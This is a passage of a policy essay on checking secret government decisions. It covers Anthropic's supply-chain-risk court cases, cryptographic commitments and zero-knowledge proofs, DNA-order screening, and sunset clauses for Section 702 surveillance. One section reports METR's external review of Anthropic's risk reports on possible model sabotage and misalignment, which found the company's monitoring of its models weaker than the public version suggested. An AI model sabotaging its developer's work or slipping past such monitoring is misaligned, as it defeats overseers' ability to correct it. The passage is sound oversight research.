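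Undisclosed evidence seems to have made no difference. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the government had put its entire record on the public docket and had given no sign that sensitive information prevented earlier notice. In the second case, the docket reproduced in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists no classified filing. Michael's memo is dated March 2, the day before Hegseth signed the formal designation. Officials could have sent the memo to Anthropic for a reply before then without revealing any secret.

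The government won that second case, which concerned a different, broader statute. On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The statute covers "any person" who may "manipulate" a product, and lets officials delay notice when national security is urgent. The majority held that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to respond afterwards. The government had by then abandoned its claim that the company could alter an installed model, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The judges found it enough that Anthropic trains Claude and can build its restrictions into the model. They also cited government requests that Claude had refused and a dispute over Claude's use in an operation abroad.

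Judge Karen Henderson dissented on the meaning of the statute. She thought "manipulate" should cover only deceptive or subversive acts, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Otherwise the government could use the label against any contractor that enforced terms it disliked.

Since the courts applied different statutes, both could be right about the designations. They disagree more directly about the value of an early hearing. According to Anthropic's petition for rehearing, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the majority thought a hearing beforehand "would not have affected the [Secretary's] decision". That may be true, because correcting the technical error would not have settled the quarrel over contract terms. But judges who reason this way have to guess what an official would have done with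 better information. The department also gave itself about six months to remove Claude, which is hard to reconcile with the claim of urgency. Waiting a week for a reply would probably have done little harm and would have removed a false claim from the record.

The Supreme Court in London was stricter in a similar case. The Treasury had barred British financial firms from dealing with Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank, over alleged links to nuclear proliferation. In 2013 the court ruled that the Treasury should have warned the bank and heard its reply before imposing the ban. At the government's insistence, the judges also held their first closed session to read a secret judgment. They later said it had not affected the outcome.

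On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case, and the government opposed the request on November 18, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

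The evidence in the invented case of the substation flaw would be easier to challenge than the evidence in most terrorism cases. Because the company built the model, the government could show the company's engineers the dangerous sequence of requests under a confidentiality agreement and let them dispute the test. Only the informant's report would need a special advocate. But the company would argue for its own interests and would have no reason to point out dangers that the testers had missed.

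### An opponent when nobody is on trial

Many catastrophic-risk decisions have no defendant, such as when an agency sets a secret standard for all AI models or decides which virus experiments to fund. A lawyer with a security clearance and technical staff could serve as a standing opponent, making the best case against whatever the agency proposes. If the agency wants to delay a model, the opponent would argue that the flaw is minor or that a shorter delay would do. If it wants to allow the release, the opponent would argue for the people an attack would harm.

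The Page case suggests that the opponent needs the working file and the right to question other agencies, because the finished submission does not show what its drafters left out. The surveillance court's experience suggests that the opponent should choose which issues to raise. A permanent office would also see many cases, so it could notice the kind of contradictions that exposed the false-passport evidence. An emergency order could take effect at once, and the opponent could challenge it within days.

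Paying someone to disagree has a drawback. In a 2001 experiment, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that people assigned to play devil's advocate stimulated less original thinking than people who really disagreed. Sincere critics, however, may overstate their case. In 1976 the CIA let a group of outside hardliners, known as Team B, challenge its estimates of Soviet power. Team B predicted that the Soviets would have 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, about twice the number built. It also found no evidence of a new Soviet system for detecting submarines, but suggested that one might exist anyway. Officials should therefore answer the critic in writing, and someone who did not write the original proposal should decide between them.

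## Can a secret be checked without being revealed?

A standing opponent and a cleared reviewer both have to read the secret file. Each extra reader might leak it, and the public still has to take the reader's word for what it contains. Other methods let outsiders check part of a secret decision while fewer people, or none, see the secret. They range from simply requiring officials to publish a little more to elaborate uses of cryptography, the mathematics of protecting information.

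### Counts, redactions and a trusted reader

A government can publish how often it has used a power without describing any particular use. In the invented case, it could report each year how many AI models it tested, how many it delayed and for how long. Publishing such figures does almost no harm to security, but they mislead if officials count the wrong thing. The Justice Department told Congress that it had made 212 applications for business records under the surveillance law in 2012. A few of those applications covered the call records of most Americans, but a reader would have assumed that the total meant a couple of hundred investigations. The number of people affected would have been a far better figure to publish.

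Redacted documents give outsiders more information. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires large AI developers to publish a yearly framework describing how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new model. Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, according to ZwillGen's *Artificial Intelligence*. They must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

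The stated reasons make the secrecy shallower, because readers can at least distinguish commercial redactions from security ones. But the developer chooses the reason, and the law does not require anyone outside the company to compare the redacted and full versions. A company could hide an embarrassing test result by calling it a trade secret. California's attorney general can sue over violations, but would first need a reason to suspect one.

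Anthropic has gone further by showing unredacted reports to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In a pilot review, METR (2025) received both redacted and unredacted drafts of a report on whether Claude models might sabotage the company's work. METR (2026) saw a version of a later report in the same series that included five passages missing from the public one.

In October 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the company's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning that they pursue aims their developers did not intend. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, rather than because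 of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

The withheld material included examples that led Jurkovic and colleagues to think Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so someone who read only the public version would have trusted the monitoring too much. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or cut parts of it, but it cut nothing. Jurkovic and colleagues made small edits after hearing the company's comments and changed none of their conclusions. The public therefore learned that the hidden examples counted against the monitoring, but not what the examples were. Comparing two versions of a report shows only what the company removed, so a reviewer using this method would miss anything the company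 never wrote down.

Two weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put more strain on the arrangement. METR had about 11 weeks of access to internal data and staff, and most of its team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. This time Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had kept the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

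The public and private versions of Anthropic's August report also differed on the speed-up from AI. The public version put it at "not yet" a factor of two, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). The private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR said the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

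Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. KSL reports that he defended them by saying the details were "commercially sensitive" and might show other developers how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but the first protects the company and the second protects the public, and the same redactions cover both. According to Brinsa, METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

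A reviewer in this position can still say whether a gap matters. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together, stated that no further redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. For a reader who trusts METR, this is more useful than a company's own label on a redaction. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but the companies give it free use of their models and decide what it may see.

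### Fixing a document in advance

SB 53 requires a developer to keep the full text of a document it redacts for five years. An investigator who asks for that text in the fourth year can check whether it has changed if the company published a cryptographic commitment when it redacted the document. A commitment is a published code that fixes the content of a hidden document.

The code comes from a hash function, a public calculation that turns a text of any length into a short string. A common one, SHA-256, always gives 64 characters. Capitalizing a single letter produces an unrelated string. The string for "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the string for "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody has published a practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 string, or to work back from the string to a long and unpredictable text.

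In the invented case, the agency could use a commitment as follows.

1. The testers finish a classified annex, *m*, that describes the substation flaw. The agency's computer picks a long random value, *r*.
2. The agency puts the two together, calculates the hash H(*r*, *m*), and prints the result in its public announcement of the 90-day delay. It keeps *r* and *m* secret.
3. In September, a cleared inspector receives *r* and *m*, repeats the calculation and compares the result with the announcement.
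4. If the strings match, the annex is the one that existed in March. If somebody has since changed "40 substations" to "400", they will not match.

The random value matters because an attacker may be able to guess the text. Suppose the annex is a standard form in which only the make of controller varies, and 60 makes are on the market. Without *r*, an attacker could fill in the form for each make, hash all 60 versions and see which hash matched the announcement, all in less than a second. If *r* is 256 bits long, the attacker would have to try each version with about 10⁷⁷ possible random values, which is infeasible.

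A dishonest agency could still write two annexes, one calling the flaw grave and the other calling it minor, publish both codes, and later produce whichever annex suited it. A public register with one numbered commitment per decision would prevent this. The agency could also claim to have lost *r*, so the law would have to treat a commitment that nobody can open as a failure by the agency.

A commitment would have exposed an FBI lawyer's alteration of an email in the Carter Page case. If the CIA had filed a hash of every message it sent the FBI about surveillance targets, a court clerk could have detected the change without judging what the email meant. This check would not have revealed the facts that agents left out of the surveillance applications.

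Developers could commit to AI models too. With a hash of the weights that the government tested, an inspector could later confirm that the company had released the same model unaltered.

### Proving a fact without showing the evidence

Someone eventually has to see the document to check a commitment. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this by convincing a sceptic that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

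A standard illustration uses two balls that are identical except that one is red and the other green. A woman wants to convince a colour-blind friend that they differ, without telling him which is which. He puts them behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. She then says whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, with a 1 in 2 chance of being right each time, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be 1 in 1,048,576. If she is right all 20 times, he is convinced that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which one is red.

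Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced zero-knowledge proofs in the 1980s. In later versions, the prover publishes one short file that anyone can check, so the two sides don't need to exchange messages. The agency in the invented case could prove, without revealing anything about controllers, that the annex behind its published code carries an authorized official's digital signature and orders a delay of no more than 90 days.

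Secure multiparty computation lets several parties calculate a joint result without showing each other their figures. Suppose three agencies have secretly delayed 4, 7 and 2 models, and want to publish only the total. Each agency splits its number into three random-looking shares that add up to it, counting only the last two digits of any sum.

| | Share for A | Share for B | Share for C | Last two digits of the sum |
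|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency A (4 delays) | 61 | 88 | 55 | 04 |
| Agency B (7 delays) | 12 | 40 | 55 | 07 |
| Agency C (2 delays) | 33 | 90 | 79 | 02 |
| Sum that each agency announces | 06 | 18 | 89 | 13 |

Each agency adds up the shares it holds and announces the result. The three results give 13, the correct total, although no agency has seen another's figure. Two agencies that pooled what they knew could subtract their own figures from the total to find the third's, so the method protects participants better when there are many of them. Employers in Boston have used it to calculate the pay gap between men and women without handing over their payrolls. But if an agency enters 2 when the true figure is 20, the calculation will use the false figure and give the wrong total.

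### Surveillance orders

American courts seal many orders for electronic surveillance so that suspects don't find out about them. Stephen Smith, then a federal magistrate judge in Houston, estimated in 2012 that magistrate judges like him had issued more than 30,000 secret orders in a single year. Courts are supposed to unseal them eventually, but nearly all the orders his own court sealed "until further order" from 1995 to 2007 were still sealed in 2008. Smith proposed giving each order a public cover sheet that lists a few facts about it.

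*Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park, Shaar and colleagues, 2018) describes a cryptographic version of this idea. When a judge signs an order, the court posts a commitment to it on a public ledger that nobody can edit, along with any facts the court is willing to disclose, such as the date the seal should expire. The investigators post a commitment to the request they send to the telephone or internet company, and the company posts a commitment to the data it hands over. Each then adds a zero-knowledge proof that its step is consistent with the one before, for example that the investigators asked only for accounts the judge had named. Anyone can check the proofs and see when a seal has passed its expiry date.

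The courts use multiparty computation to produce statistics. The calculation would slow down badly as more judges joined if every judge's computer had to take part in every step, so the design copies the structure of the courts. Judges send shares of their figures to the twelve regional appeals courts, whose computers do the calculation together. No appeals court sees an individual judge's figures.

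Frankle and colleagues built a prototype to measure the system's performance. A proof took up a few hundred bytes, and anyone could check it in milliseconds, although producing it took much longer. Adding up figures required little communication between the computers, whereas questions such as whether a total exceeds some threshold required far more. They concluded that the system could run at the scale of the federal judiciary. If that is right, persuading judges and clerks to enter every order would be a bigger obstacle than computing power.

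The proofs also depend on a one-time setup that produces secret numbers. Anyone who kept those numbers could forge a proof, so several institutions that distrust one another would have to run the setup together. The ledger contains only what people post, so investigators who tapped a line without an order would leave no trace on it unless the telephone company, or somebody else who noticed, posted a record that didn't match.

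### Nuclear warheads

A treaty may require a country to dismantle warheads, and arms-control inspectors need to know that the objects going into the dismantling plant are real warheads. The host country will not let the inspectors measure the warheads closely, because the measurements would reveal their design.

Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (2014), explain their solution with marbles. Alice wants to prove to Bob that her two cups hold the same number of marbles, without revealing that number. If each cup holds 37, she secretly prepares two buckets with 63 marbles each. Bob chooses which cup to pour into which bucket. Both buckets then hold 100 marbles, and Bob learns nothing about how many were in each cup.

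If Alice cheats with cups of 37 and 30, she can prepare buckets of 63 and 70 and hope that Bob pairs them as she wants. Half the time he won't, and the buckets will hold 107 and 93. Over five fresh rounds, her chance of escaping detection is 1 in 32, or about 3 percent.

In the real scheme, one cup is a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine, and the other is a warhead awaiting dismantlement. The marbles are neutrons, which are beamed through each object into a panel of detectors. The number that gets through at each point depends on the material in the way. The host has already loaded each detector with the count needed to bring the expected number of neutrons up to a fixed total, and the inspector chooses which panel goes behind which object. If the objects match, every detector ends at that same total and the picture is blank.

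Neutron counts vary by chance, and larger counts vary more, so this variation might have revealed the warhead's design. The scheme prevents this by giving the preloaded counts the same kind of random variation. If the intended total is 5,000, every detector ends at 5,000 give or take about 71 (the square root of 5,000), however many neutrons the warhead contributed. The detectors are small vials in which passing neutrons leave visible bubbles. Glaser and colleagues chose them over electronic detectors because either side might hide a back door in electronics.

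The 2014 paper tested the idea in a computer simulation of an unclassified object. Two years later, Philippe and colleagues built a version and used it to distinguish arrangements of metal cubes. Their experiment is good evidence that the physics works, but it is still some way from a treaty inspection with real warheads.

The blank picture shows only that two objects match. If the reference is a dummy, a matching dummy will pass. Inspectors might guard against this by picking the reference at random from missiles on active duty, since a country is unlikely to deploy many fakes. The host also faces a risk, because if a technician misaligns a warhead by mistake, the picture won't be blank and may reveal part of the design.

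### DNA orders

Companies that make DNA to order try to avoid supplying the parts of a dangerous virus. Screening each order against a list of hazards raises two secrecy problems. The customer's sequence may be a trade secret, and a complete list of hazards would draw attention to sequences that an attacker might not have considered.

SecureDNA, a free service from a Swiss foundation, lets a company screen DNA orders against a list of hazardous sequences without exposing the orders or the list. Hashing the list would not be enough to protect it, because an attacker could hash every short piece of every published virus genome and see which were on it. SecureDNA prevents this with a secret key. Random values, which solved the same problem for the annex, would not work here because a sequence has to give the same code each time.

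1. The DNA company's computer cuts the order into short overlapping pieces, turns each into a number, and disguises the number with a random value.
2. It sends the disguised numbers to several key servers. Each applies its share of the secret key without seeing the piece or holding the whole key.
3. The company's computer removes its disguise, which leaves a code that only the full key could have produced.
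4. It sends the codes to a database of hazards encoded with the same key, which looks for matches.

The company can remove the disguise after the key server has applied its key, as an example with small numbers shows. Suppose the piece is the number 5, the disguise is cubing, and the key is squaring. The company sends 125 (5³), and the server squares it and returns 15,625. The company takes the cube root and gets 25 (5²). This is the same code the server would have produced by squaring 5 directly, but the server never received the 5. The real system uses a kind of arithmetic in which nobody can practically undo the key's step without the key.

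Baum and colleagues reported in *A System Capable of Verifiably and Privately Screening Global DNA Synthesis* (2024) that their system had screened 67 million base pairs of DNA for suppliers in the United States, Europe and China. It handles orders as short as 30 base pairs. The figures show that the cryptography is fast enough for daily business, although they come from the system's own developers.

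An attacker could still learn the list by submitting huge numbers of sequences and noting which ones the system refused, so SecureDNA limits how many each customer may submit. In 2025, Sherman and colleagues published a security analysis showing that an attacker who controlled one corrupted server could get around this limit, because the login procedure did not reliably identify customers to the servers. They had not broken the underlying cryptography, and SecureDNA adopted their repair in a later version. Outsiders could find the fault because SecureDNA had published its code, which it could do without publishing the list.

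Screening also doesn't stop orders placed with suppliers that don't use it, or orders for sequences the list doesn't cover. In a 2023 test by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 36 of 38 DNA suppliers shipped disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. One of the researchers, Kevin Esvelt, also helped found SecureDNA, so he had an interest in showing that existing screening was poor, but that interest doesn't easily explain why the suppliers shipped the fragments. Keeping the list secret also prevents most biologists from checking it for omissions or for harmless sequences included by mistake.

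### A valid proof of the wrong thing

The National Security Agency checked telephone records each day against a list of numbers, most of which did not meet the required standard of suspicion. Zero-knowledge proofs might have exposed this years earlier. If the surveillance court had demanded, with each day's check, a proof that every number on the list had a signed finding of suspicion, the agency could not have produced one for that list.

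But the proof would have been valid even if analysts in a hurry had signed thousands of findings without reading them. It also would not have addressed the larger complaint about how officials interpreted Section 215, because officials can prove that a programme follows a rule even when the rule is bad.

Cryptography could likewise answer only some of the questions about the substation flaw. It could establish that the government tested the model the company meant to release, that the recorded result is the one the testers got, and that the delay stayed within its legal limit. Somebody would still have to read the file and argue about whether the test resembled a real attack, whether the informant was telling the truth, and whether 90 days was a sensible delay.

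## Do sunset clauses force a real second look?

A reviewer, an opposing lawyer or a cryptographic proof can expose a weakness in a secret decision, but officials can often carry on anyway. A sunset clause puts more pressure on them because it ends a legal power on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Officials who want to keep the power have to ask for it again.

Suppose Congress had given the president a permanent power to delay AI models, as in the invented case, and later regretted it. The president could veto a repeal, and overriding the veto would take two-thirds of both chambers, or 290 of 435 representatives and 67 of 100 senators if everyone voted. If the power had an expiry date, opponents could end it by blocking its renewal, either with 218 votes in the House or with 41 senators, enough to keep a bill from a final vote. A smaller group whose votes the supporters needed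 for renewal could ask for something in return, such as a change in the law or the release of a document.

How much pressure a sunset clause puts on legislators to reconsider a power depends on how it is drafted. A six-month power comes up for renewal before anyone has much evidence about it, while a ten-year power may come up after the legislators who had doubts have left office. It also depends on who can renew the power. US presidents can extend a national emergency each year by themselves, and the one that President Carter declared over Iran in November 1979 was still in force in 2025. When a power expires, it can disappear or be replaced by an older, narrower law. Legislators can require a public report some months before the expiry date to inform their decision. They can also add a savings clause, which avoids an abrupt stop by keeping existing orders in force after the power expires,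 but this lets officials keep acting under those orders for as long as they last.

### Eighteen years of Section 702

Under Section 702, the US foreign surveillance programme, the Attorney General and the director of national intelligence write a yearly certification that sets out how agencies will choose targets and search what they collect. If the surveillance court approves it, the government can order US communications companies to help it collect foreigners' messages for up to a year, without a court order for each target. The programme had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

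| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2007 | Congress passes a six-month forerunner, the Protect America Act, which expires in February 2008 |
| July 10, 2008 | The FISA Amendments Act creates Section 702, to expire at the end of 2012 |
| December 30, 2012 | President Obama signs a renewal to the end of 2017 |
| January 19, 2018 | President Trump signs a renewal to the end of 2023 |
| December 22, 2023 | The annual defence bill extends the power to April 2024 |
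| April 20, 2024 | President Biden signs a renewal to April 20, 2026 |
| March 17, 2026 | The surveillance court approves another year of collection in a secret opinion |
| April 17–18, 2026 | Five-year and 18-month renewals fail in the House, and Congress extends the power to April 30 |
| April 29, 2026 | The House passes a three-year renewal, 235–191 |
| April 30, 2026 | Congress passes a short extension to June 12 instead |
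| June 11, 2026 | The House rejects another short extension, 198–218 |
| June 12, 2026 | Section 702 expires |
| March 17, 2027 | The court's approval runs out |

The early renewals changed little. In 2012 the Senate took up the renewal bill in the last week of the year and rejected every amendment. In 2018 Congress required the FBI to get a court order before reading Americans' messages in some criminal investigations, but the government reported obtaining none over the next four years.

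The 2024 law did more, writing the FBI's internal approval procedures for searches about Americans into statute. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, counted 56 reforms in all, according to Reason's *Trump Backs Section 702 Reauthorization After Once Calling To 'KILL FISA'* (2026). The law also widened the range of companies that must assist, so a second look can expand a power as well as limit it. The critics' main demand, a warrant before officials search for an American's messages, failed in the House on a 212–212 tie.

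In April 2026 the critics used the deadline to bargain. More than a dozen Republicans blocked a five-year renewal, and about 20 helped defeat an 18-month one, according to Newsmax's *Trump Signs 10-Day FISA Fix After House GOP Revolt* (2026). The House then passed a three-year bill that would have required a lawyer's approval for targeted reviews of Americans' information and punished misuse with up to five years in prison. But Speaker Mike Johnson had won votes for the bill by adding an unrelated ban on a digital dollar, and the Senate's Republican leader had already ruled out that ban, KIOS's *House extends a controversial spy tool, but Senate path is unclear* (2026) reports.

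By early June, a three-year renewal with moderate reforms seemed possible. Then Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing regulator known for using his post to attack the president's perceived enemies, as acting director of national intelligence. Even Democrats close to the intelligence agencies refused to renew the power while Pulte was the pick, according to Michigan Public's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026).

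Distrust of the person in charge is a reasonable ground for refusing a secret power, since outsiders can't easily check how that person uses it. But it meant Section 702 expired over an appointment, not over any finding about whether the programme worked. Two days after the lapse, Trump added another unrelated condition, writing that he opposed renewal unless Congress attached his elections bill.

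### Why the lapse did not stop collection

When Congress created Section 702 in 2008, it included a savings clause. Any order in effect when the power expires continues until the order's own end date, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains. The surveillance court had approved a year of collection in March, so the agencies could continue for nine months after the lapse. Companies must still obey the government's instructions and are legally protected when they do. The court can enforce those instructions. In a similar dispute in 2008, it ruled that Yahoo was still bound by an order issued under the Protect America Act, which had expired.

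Himes, who supported renewal, had warned that letting the power expire would put Americans "at severe risk". Broadband Breakfast's *Congress Extends Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Deadline* (2026) reports that some telecommunications carriers indicated they might stop taking part for fear of lawsuits. On June 6, two senior Republican senators asked the administration to look for other ways to watch the same targets and, if necessary, to draft an executive order authorizing surveillance.

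Critics had predicted that the lapse would have very little effect. The Brennan Center's *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027* called it a myth that surveillance would "go dark", and an American Civil Liberties Union lawyer told States Newsroom that he expected "no immediate consequences". Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, told NPR that the lapse was clearly not a horrific risk, but that it was irresponsible to accept any risk that Congress could remove with a vote.

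Collection did continue, so the critics were right about the main point. Gerstell's smaller worry is harder to judge, because if a company refused to cooperate, a closed court would hear the case and the public might not find out for years.

The savings clause therefore moved the real deadline from June 12, 2026, to March 17, 2027. Officials can exploit such a clause by obtaining a fresh order shortly before a power expires, which under Section 702 can gain them at most a year. The government has renewed its instructions to companies before the expiry date for this reason, according to Mondaq's *Congress Again Approaches Deadline for Extending FISA 702 Authorities*.

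After that, the government would generally need a separate court order for each target, as it did for Carter Page. A court that received 1,318 applications in 2018 could not handle 350,000 targets this way. Losing the power would hurt the agencies severely, which gives critics leverage as March approaches. Because of the clause, supporters also cannot use the threat of an immediate blackout to rush through a renewal without changes.

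### A secret opinion in a public debate

The court opinion that kept the programme running was secret while Congress debated renewal. The surveillance court's opinions are classified when issued, and officials then review them for release. The public knows from press reports that the court objected to filters that let analysts reach Americans' messages without the approvals and records the 2024 law requires. It held that narrowing search results to one American's messages counts as a search for that person, but it still approved another year of collection. The Justice Department is appealing, according to CyberScoop.

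Legislators who had read the opinion could not discuss it in public. Wyden had allowed the April 30 extension only after the two leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee agreed to press for the opinion's release, as Nextgov's *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal* (2026) reports. They wrote that they expected publication within 15 days, but their letter did not bind the executive, and officials published nothing. On June 3 Wyden (2026) told colleagues that the opinion described "serious abuses" and that they could read the details in a classified letter at the Senate's security office.

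The law also gave officials 180 days, until September 13, to release the opinion or publish an unclassified summary of its legal conclusions. They missed that date too, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*. On November 24 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, or EPIC, sued for a copy of the opinion.

Officials may have good reason to hide how the filters work, since a target who understood them might avoid notice. That reason does not justify withholding the court's interpretation of what counts as a search. The interpretation applies to every American whose messages are in the database, so keeping it secret made this another case of secret law.

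Congress would have voted without the opinion even if officials had met the 180-day deadline for publishing it. The court approves the certification in March and the power was due to expire in April, but the public version of the opinion isn't due until September. The previous year's opinion, also from March, came out on September 12, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2025). An expiry date in late autumn would have given legislators and voters time to read that year's opinion before a vote.

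### Will the defence bill restore it?

Supporters hoped to restore Section 702 before the new Congress met in January 2027. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, described a plan to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. The director of national intelligence, the Attorney General and the director of the CIA wrote to Congress in November, warning that delay would endanger lives. More than 25 civil-society groups replied that adding the power during final negotiations would avoid a proper debate and vote.

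Democrats had just won both chambers, and Himes was in line to chair the House Intelligence Committee. He openly argued for acting at once because Congress would pass "a very different 702" early in the new year, according to Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*. He was in effect asking the outgoing Congress to take the second look because he expected the incoming one to examine the law more closely.

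The bill had not restored the power by December 4. Senate Republican leader John Thune said on December 3 that negotiations were continuing and that a text might appear over the weekend (Richman, 2026, *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill*). Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026) reports that some lawmakers feared disputes over the war with Iran and the bill's cost would cause the defence bill itself to fail for the first time in decades.

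### Section 215 and Britain's temporary laws

Section 215, the basis of the telephone-records programme, expired on March 15, 2020, and Congress had still not restored it four years later. The House had passed a renewal a few days before the expiry. In May 2020 the Senate passed its own version, which gave outside experts a larger role in the surveillance court, but Trump threatened a veto and the House never voted on it. The FBI relied instead on an older law that covered only the records of a few kinds of business, such as hotels, storage companies and car-rental firms.

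The savings clause for Section 215 was looser than the one for Section 702. It let the FBI keep using the expired power in any investigation that began before March 15, 2020, and for any offence that began or occurred before then. An investigation of a foreign intelligence service or a terrorist group can stay open for decades, so part of the power could survive with no end date. This makes the clause much harder to enforce than one tied to the life of a court order.

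British experience shows how an expiry date can become a formality. In November 1974, after bombs killed 21 people in two Birmingham pubs, Parliament took about two days to pass the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act. The act let police hold suspects for up to seven days without charge and let ministers ban people from Great Britain. Parliament had to renew the act every six months, later every year, and re-enacted it several times. The temporary powers lasted until a permanent terrorism act replaced them in 2001. Roy Jenkins, the Home Secretary who introduced them, later wrote that he did not regret it but would have been horrified to learn how long they would last.

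The Labour Party voted against renewal for more than a decade while in opposition and lost every time. A British government normally controls a majority in the House of Commons, so it risks little by asking for renewal, while in the United States a hostile chamber can refuse. The procedure was also weak. MPs renewed control orders, introduced in 2005, by approving a short document, usually after no more than 90 minutes of debate. They could not amend the document, which left opponents with almost nothing to bargain for.

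Parliament used a similar method during the pandemic. The Coronavirus Act 2020 had a two-year limit and a Commons vote every six months, and MPs voted 330 to 24 to keep it in force that September. Most of it expired on time. But the government imposed England's lockdowns mainly under a 1984 public-health law with no expiry date, so the scheduled votes did not decide the measures that affected people most.

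### What the research has found

Legal scholars have mostly studied sunset clauses through cases like these. John Finn, in "Sunset Clauses and Democratic Deliberation" (2010), doubts that an expiry date alone can make legislators deliberate about antiterrorism laws. Legislators also need information about how officials have used the power, and enough independence to act on it. John Ip, in "Sunset Clauses and Counterterrorism Legislation" (2013), finds that renewal debates have often fallen short of what supporters of sunsets promised, but he does not think legislators should give up the clauses.

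Sofia Ranchordás is more hopeful. In *Constitutional Sunsets and Experimental Legislation* (2014), she defends temporary laws as a way to act under uncertainty, as long as someone evaluates the results before the laws expire. She distinguishes a sunset clause from an experimental law, which applies a rule to a limited group or for a limited time to learn whether it works. A rule on delaying AI models could combine the two. Officials could record in advance what they expected each delay to achieve, and Congress could compare those predictions with the results before deciding whether to renew the rule.

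In *The Constitutional Value of Sunset Clauses* (2017), Antonios Kouroutakis traces the clauses' history in Britain and argues that expiry dates can protect a legislature's control over the executive. In "Snoozing Democracy" (2016), he and Ranchordás consider the danger that governments will keep extending emergency laws and so postpone the real debate.

Canada offers a rare case of a legislature that refused a renewal the government wanted. After September 11, 2001, Parliament gave police the power to arrest people to prevent terrorism and judges the power to compel witnesses to testify. Both powers were set to expire after five years. By 2007 police had never used the arrest power, and the one attempt to compel a witness had ended without testimony. The House of Commons voted 159–124 against an extension. It probably helped that the government lacked a majority and that members could see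 the powers had hardly been used. Parliament brought both powers back in 2013 with another five-year limit.

Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, setting expiry dates for government agencies, and about 35 US states followed within five years. Around a dozen later repealed or suspended their laws, partly because reviewing so many agencies took more work than expected. Texas kept its system and has abolished about 40 agencies. Its review commission has permanent staff who publish a report on each agency before the legislature votes. The Texas experience supports Finn's and Ranchordás's emphasis on information, although a licensing board is easier to assess in public than a secret surveillance programme.

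None of this work can show what would have happened to the same powers without an expiry date. Counting how many laws expire would also miss part of the effect, because officials may accept limits to secure a renewal, as they did in 2024.

### Does an expiry date make a bad law easier to pass?

Critics of sunset clauses argue that a legislator who would reject a permanent power may accept a temporary one, and that renewal then becomes routine. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 fits this account fairly well. Congress passed it six weeks after the September 11 attacks, with expiry dates on 16 surveillance provisions to reassure doubters. The House Judiciary Committee held about a dozen hearings before the deadline, which is more scrutiny than most laws get after they pass, but in 2006 Congress made 14 of the 16 provisions permanent.

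The 2024 renewal of Section 702 is an even better example. Johnson first proposed a five-year term, and Republican critics blocked the bill. It passed after he cut the term to two years. The shorter term may well have won votes from critics who could otherwise have demanded a warrant requirement in return.

The objection is weaker for laws passed in a panic. Parliament would almost certainly have approved the 1974 powers without a time limit, so the limit did little to help them pass, though it also did little to end them later. The risk is greatest when the vote is close, because opponents may then accept a promise of later review instead of a safeguard they could have won immediately. A legislature that creates a power to delay AI models should therefore decide in the original law, rather than at the first renewal, how dangerous a model must be to justify a delay and what right there is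 to challenge one.

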